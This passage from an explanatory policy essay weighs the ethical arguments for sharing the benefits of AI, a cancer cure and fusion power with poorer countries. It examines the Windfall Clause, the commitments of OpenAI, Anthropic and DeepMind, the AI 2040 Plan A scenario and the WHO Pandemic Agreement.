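The human rights argument draws on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of 1948, which gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their case on a narrower right, to what people need for a minimally decent life, including health. If a technology is the best practical way to provide this and governments fail to act, the duty can pass to whoever controls the technology. They admit that the argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met, and that it may not cover every technology. It fits a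 cancer cure well but fusion power less well, because a village without electricity could usually get it sooner from solar panels.

Their argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. It holds that a company ought to do something extraordinarily good if it can do so at little cost to itself. Critics reply that advanced technology is hugely expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would compare the cost with the benefit, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too. In the earlier pricing example, a company that sold its cure to the poor country at cost would treat ten million people and give up $5 billion, about 9% of its possible profit. That loss is small relative to the benefit, but most shareholders would consider it significant.

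Nobody chooses where to be born, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider this inequality unfair and see technology as a way to reduce it. Their case for providing technology instead of money is partly practical: rich countries are not sending enough money, and access to technology strongly affects how countries develop. Some critics agree that the world is unfair but deny that anyone has a duty to correct unfairness they did not cause.

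The argument from shared knowledge is that every invention uses ideas that people around the world have built up over centuries, so those who profit from inventions should give something back, regardless of need or luck. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people do not owe payment for benefits they merely receive. But AI companies deliberately collect public knowledge on an industrial scale. DeepMind, for example, trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories, many of them publicly funded, had placed in an open database.

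It is harder to show that everyone contributed, including young children and people on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can separate the contributions, so the practical choice is to include everyone. That is a sensible rule for dividing a fund, but it does not show that each person has earned a share.

The argument from economic justice is that the rules of the world economy are unfair, and that those who benefit from them share responsibility for putting this right. Drug patents could be an example. Most members of the World Trade Organization must grant them, whether or not the owner ever sells the medicine in their country. A government that enforces a foreign company's patent has a fair complaint if its own patients wait many years for the drug. Philosophers disagree about whether trade and treaties create duties as strong as those between citizens of one country.

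#### Inventors, investors and taxpayers

Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of people who make discoveries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that those who contribute more may deserve more, and that investors need a fair return if they are to fund the next invention. They reject only the claim that an inventor may keep all the benefits.

National taxpayers have a claim too. Ekaterina Cleary and colleagues found in 2018 that research funded by the US National Institutes of Health had contributed to all 210 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2016. Americans could reasonably ask for lower prices or a share of the profits in return. But they would have little reason to object if a company in Malawi made the same pill for local patients, because Americans would have no less of it. The claims conflict only over what one country gets at another's expense, such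 as the first year's doses or the tax on the owner's profits.

These arguments suggest that the owner of a breakthrough owes something to people elsewhere, but they don't establish how much. A promise to share would have to include a number for a court to enforce it.

### What owners could promise to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts possible promises by what would be shared. A company or country could share the resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, or the money those systems earn. The table adds rough equivalents for a cure and a fusion plant.

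| Promise | AI systems | Cancer cure | Fusion plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, data, training | Cell lines, trial data, training | Test machines, components, training |
| Access | Apps, online access to a model, downloadable models | Doses, or a licence to make them | Electricity, or a licence to build plants |
| Proceeds | A share of profits or tax revenue | The same | The same |

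The best form of sharing depends on the motive. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms), and the sharer's geopolitical interests. Free doses would support growth by keeping people healthy enough to work, but they would do little for self-determination, which requires licences and know-how. A government that wants diplomatic support in return may prefer to share something it can withdraw, such as online access to an AI model.

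Dennis and colleagues also identify five difficulties. One is that sharing may be redundant if markets would spread the benefits anyway. Markets are more likely to spread AI systems than cures. By January 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, although the companies excluded China, Russia, Iran and a few others. New drugs have often taken many years to reach poor countries.

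Sharing may also be very hard to arrange, because the companies and governments that would have to agree want different things. It may increase risks by spreading dangerous capabilities or intensifying a race. These risks are serious for AI systems and some fusion materials, but minimal for a cancer pill. Leading states may block sharing for strategic reasons, as the United States does with advanced chips.

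The fifth difficulty is coercion. A powerful country could threaten to stop sharing unless the recipient changed its policies. The threat matters more if the recipient still needs the supplier. A patient who has been cured no longer does, but a hospital that relies on a foreign AI model for its diagnoses could lose access within hours, and a country with a foreign-owned fusion plant could lose part of its electricity.

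A broken promise can also leave a country worse off than no promise. Suppose Kenya plans a cancer drug factory that would take five years to build, then cancels it because a donor offers free doses. If the donor stops after three years, Kenya has no doses and still needs five years to build the factory. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures such as digital infrastructure. The equivalent for cancer would be pathology laboratories, which would be useful whichever company found a cure.

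### The Windfall Clause

A promise to share proceeds is practical because nobody has to guess which technology will succeed. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. The amount depends on the company's profit as a share of the world's total output. The table shows their illustrative rates, with dollar amounts based on the size of the world economy in 2026, about $120 trillion.

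| Share of world output | Annual profit | Rate on profit in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. A company earning $2 trillion a year would owe 1% of $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion, plus 20% of the top $800 billion, or $160 billion. The total of about $171 billion is 8.5% of its profit and more than the United States has spent on PEPFAR, its HIV programme, since 2003.

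Very few companies have ever earned enough to owe anything under the clause. Saudi Aramco would owe about $400 million at these rates on its 2022 profit of $161 billion, one of the largest in history. A cancer cure would probably not trigger any payment. The company in the pricing example would owe nothing even if it earned its whole $54.5 billion in one year.

A fusion company might eventually earn enough to owe money under the clause. The world uses about 30 billion MWh of electricity a year, worth $3 trillion at $100 per MWh. A company that made a tenth of that in profit, or $300 billion, would owe $1.8 billion. To reach the 20% bracket, a company would probably have to do a large part of the world's work with AI. The clause therefore suits AI itself much better than any single discovery.

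A company might sign a promise to share in order to attract staff or win public goodwill. If it saw a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion in some future year, the promise's expected cost for that year would be $1.7 billion. The promise becomes more expensive as the company's prospects improve, and a publicly traded company has many more owners to persuade.

The company could make its promise enforceable by signing a contract with a charity that would receive the money and could sue for it. American courts often refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift, so lawyers would need to write the contract as an exchange. Shareholders might object, but US courts usually let directors make gifts that could plausibly help the business.

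A bigger danger is that a company will evade its promise. A company on its way to $2 trillion could move its best AI into a new firm that never signed the contract, or ask a friendly government to override it. If either worked, people in other countries could do little about it.

Some proposals would set up a system for sharing the money before there is much to fight over. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system and for planning it now. Valenti would combine a windfall promise with an immediate fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on data centres with more than 25 MW of AI chips. At $3 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000 MW site running all year would pay about $26 million. This is tiny compared with $171 billion, but the fee does not depend on profits, and a company cannot easily hide how much electricity it uses.

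### What AI companies have promised

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, but OpenAI once had something similar. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Any profit above the caps would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent.

OpenAI removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after fifteen years. Suppose OpenAI were one day worth $10 trillion and the caps would have limited investors and staff to $1 trillion of that. The non-profit would have had $9 trillion under the old arrangement, compared with $2.6 trillion from a 26% stake.

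If OpenAI never became that valuable, the Foundation would do better with its shares, because under the caps it might have received nothing. The change gave the Foundation a more certain stake but took away most of what it would have received from an extreme windfall. OpenAI made this change after becoming one of the world's most valuable companies, when keeping the original promise would have cost investors much more than in 2019.

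#### What binds OpenAI

OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, as Dennis and colleagues point out. The charter is a public statement of principles that sets no price, share or deadline, and a foreign government could not sue OpenAI for breaking it.

The restructuring created stronger obligations. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can take it to court if it breaks them. Those commitments mostly concern safety and the Foundation's control. The Foundation has also pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for protecting society against AI's risks. It did not promise poorer countries any of this money, and it can decide how quickly to spend it.

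OpenAI's more recent proposals have focused on Americans. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes one plan, in which a public fund would hold shares in AI companies on Americans' behalf. OpenAI included the plan in an April 2026 policy paper that did not specify a corporate tax rate, according to Fortune (2026). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, dismissed the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* notes that OpenAI also reportedly offered the Trump administration a 5% stake. American politicians can tax or regulate OpenAI, so it has a strong reason to share with their voters first.

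#### What binds Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's directors must weigh profit against a public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors for ignoring that purpose. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. A government such as Kenya's could in theory buy enough shares to sue over the price of a drug. It would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest.

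Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. They could appoint people who favour cheap licences for poorer countries, but nothing requires them to. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Their donations could amount to many billions of dollars if they keep the pledge, though each founder can decide where the money goes.

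Google DeepMind's mission is to "ensure AI benefits everyone", but its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary company without even Anthropic's legal duty to weigh a public purpose. Alphabet can share a discovery when that suits its business, as it did with AlphaFold 2. Other countries that wanted an enforceable promise about a particular cure would need a contract naming the drug or type of drug, the price and the countries covered.

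### Promises between governments

A government can promise more than any one company because it can tax every company in its territory. It might promise to share benefits, such as a cure or a yearly payment, which would leave the balance of power between two countries roughly as it was. Or it might promise to change that balance by sharing power, for example by handing over the weights of its strongest AI model or giving another country a veto over how the model is used. These two kinds of promise overlap, since a large enough payment could also buy weapons.

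A promise to share a cure is easy to make because it gives away so little power. But as Stafford and Trager's model suggests, that promise would probably not persuade China to stop developing its strongest AI, because China would want some power as well as the cure.

Governments can make their promises more believable by moving in small, reversible steps, admitting inspectors, or leaving a deposit with a third party. But a deposit of $100 billion will not deter a country that expects to gain $1 trillion by cheating.

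#### Sharing the gains in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes such a bargain in detail. The group calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and they delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040. They also make AI research public and let companies in other countries catch up.

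According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. They have little say over the rules.

Americans would get far more of the money than people abroad. Benzinga reports that the US government would pay every American adult $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million a year by 2035, funded mainly by fees on computing power and robots. About four billion adults elsewhere, not counting China, would get an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. *Introducing Plan A* gives different figures for Americans, $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Based on Benzinga's figures and about 270 million American adults, people abroad would receive about 28% of the money if both payments began together, falling to 13% in 2035.

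Even so, $10,000 is more than most adults in poorer countries earn in a year today, and it would pay for a cure priced at $1,000. But the payments depend on unprecedented growth. The AI Futures Project expects the average person's real wealth to rise about 200-fold during the 2030s.

The scenario includes strong ways to enforce the limits on AI. American and Chinese inspectors would monitor data centres holding at least 98.5% of each other's chips. If the deal broke down, the two countries would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that neither could race faster than before. Each country would still regulate its own companies, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario.

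None of this protects the payments to other countries. A future Congress could cut them, as the Trump administration cut health aid in 2025, without breaking any limit on AI. China would have little reason to risk the whole agreement on Nigeria's behalf. Countries that host data centres would have some leverage, but the poorest might have none. Public research would be a more secure benefit, since nobody could take it back. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%.

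### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Governments have already negotiated one treaty that sets aside part of the supply of a future medical breakthrough. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, with 124 countries in favour, none against and 11 abstaining. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. They would donate at least half of that share (10% of their production) and sell the rest of it at affordable prices.

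If manufacturers made a billion doses in the first few months, WHO would get 200 million, at least 100 million of them free. About half the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries, so a fifth of the doses would still be far below their share of the population. But those countries would get some of the first doses, whereas COVAX had to wait behind countries that had already signed contracts.

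The set-aside does not yet bind anyone. Countries could not start signing the treaty until they had agreed on an annex about sharing germs and the products made from them. They had planned to finish the annex by May 2026. The treaty then needs 60 ratifications to come into force. WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40, and that took 21 months. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, rejected the pandemic negotiations in 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

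The treaty's main advantage over a general pledge is that it would give manufacturers something in return. Countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous germs, and companies that used them would sign contracts with WHO. The idea grew out of a dispute over bird flu. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed that manufacturers receiving flu samples through its network would promise part of their future pandemic vaccines or other help. WHO has since signed such contracts with several large companies, but no flu pandemic has tested them.

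If a manufacturer broke its contract, WHO could take it to arbitration or stop sending it samples. Withholding samples is a weak threat once a germ's genetic sequence is public. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a sequence that Chinese scientists had published, without a sample of the virus. WHO would have even less power over a government that banned exports, as India did in 2021. WHO could reduce the risk from export bans by signing contracts with factories in several countries.

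Neither the treaty nor the flu contracts cover cancer or fusion. Countries that want a cancer cure can still bargain for it, because companies need patients for clinical trials. A group of countries could refuse to approve a trial unless the company promised to license the drug to them, or reserve part of its production for them, if it worked. Four Latin American countries took part in Gilead's lenacapavir trials without such a guarantee, and Gilead left them out of its licence. A country that demanded a guarantee on its own might lose the trial to a neighbour, so countries would do better to negotiate together. If AI greatly increases the number of drugs ready for testing, companies will have to compete harder for patients, and these countries could ask for more.
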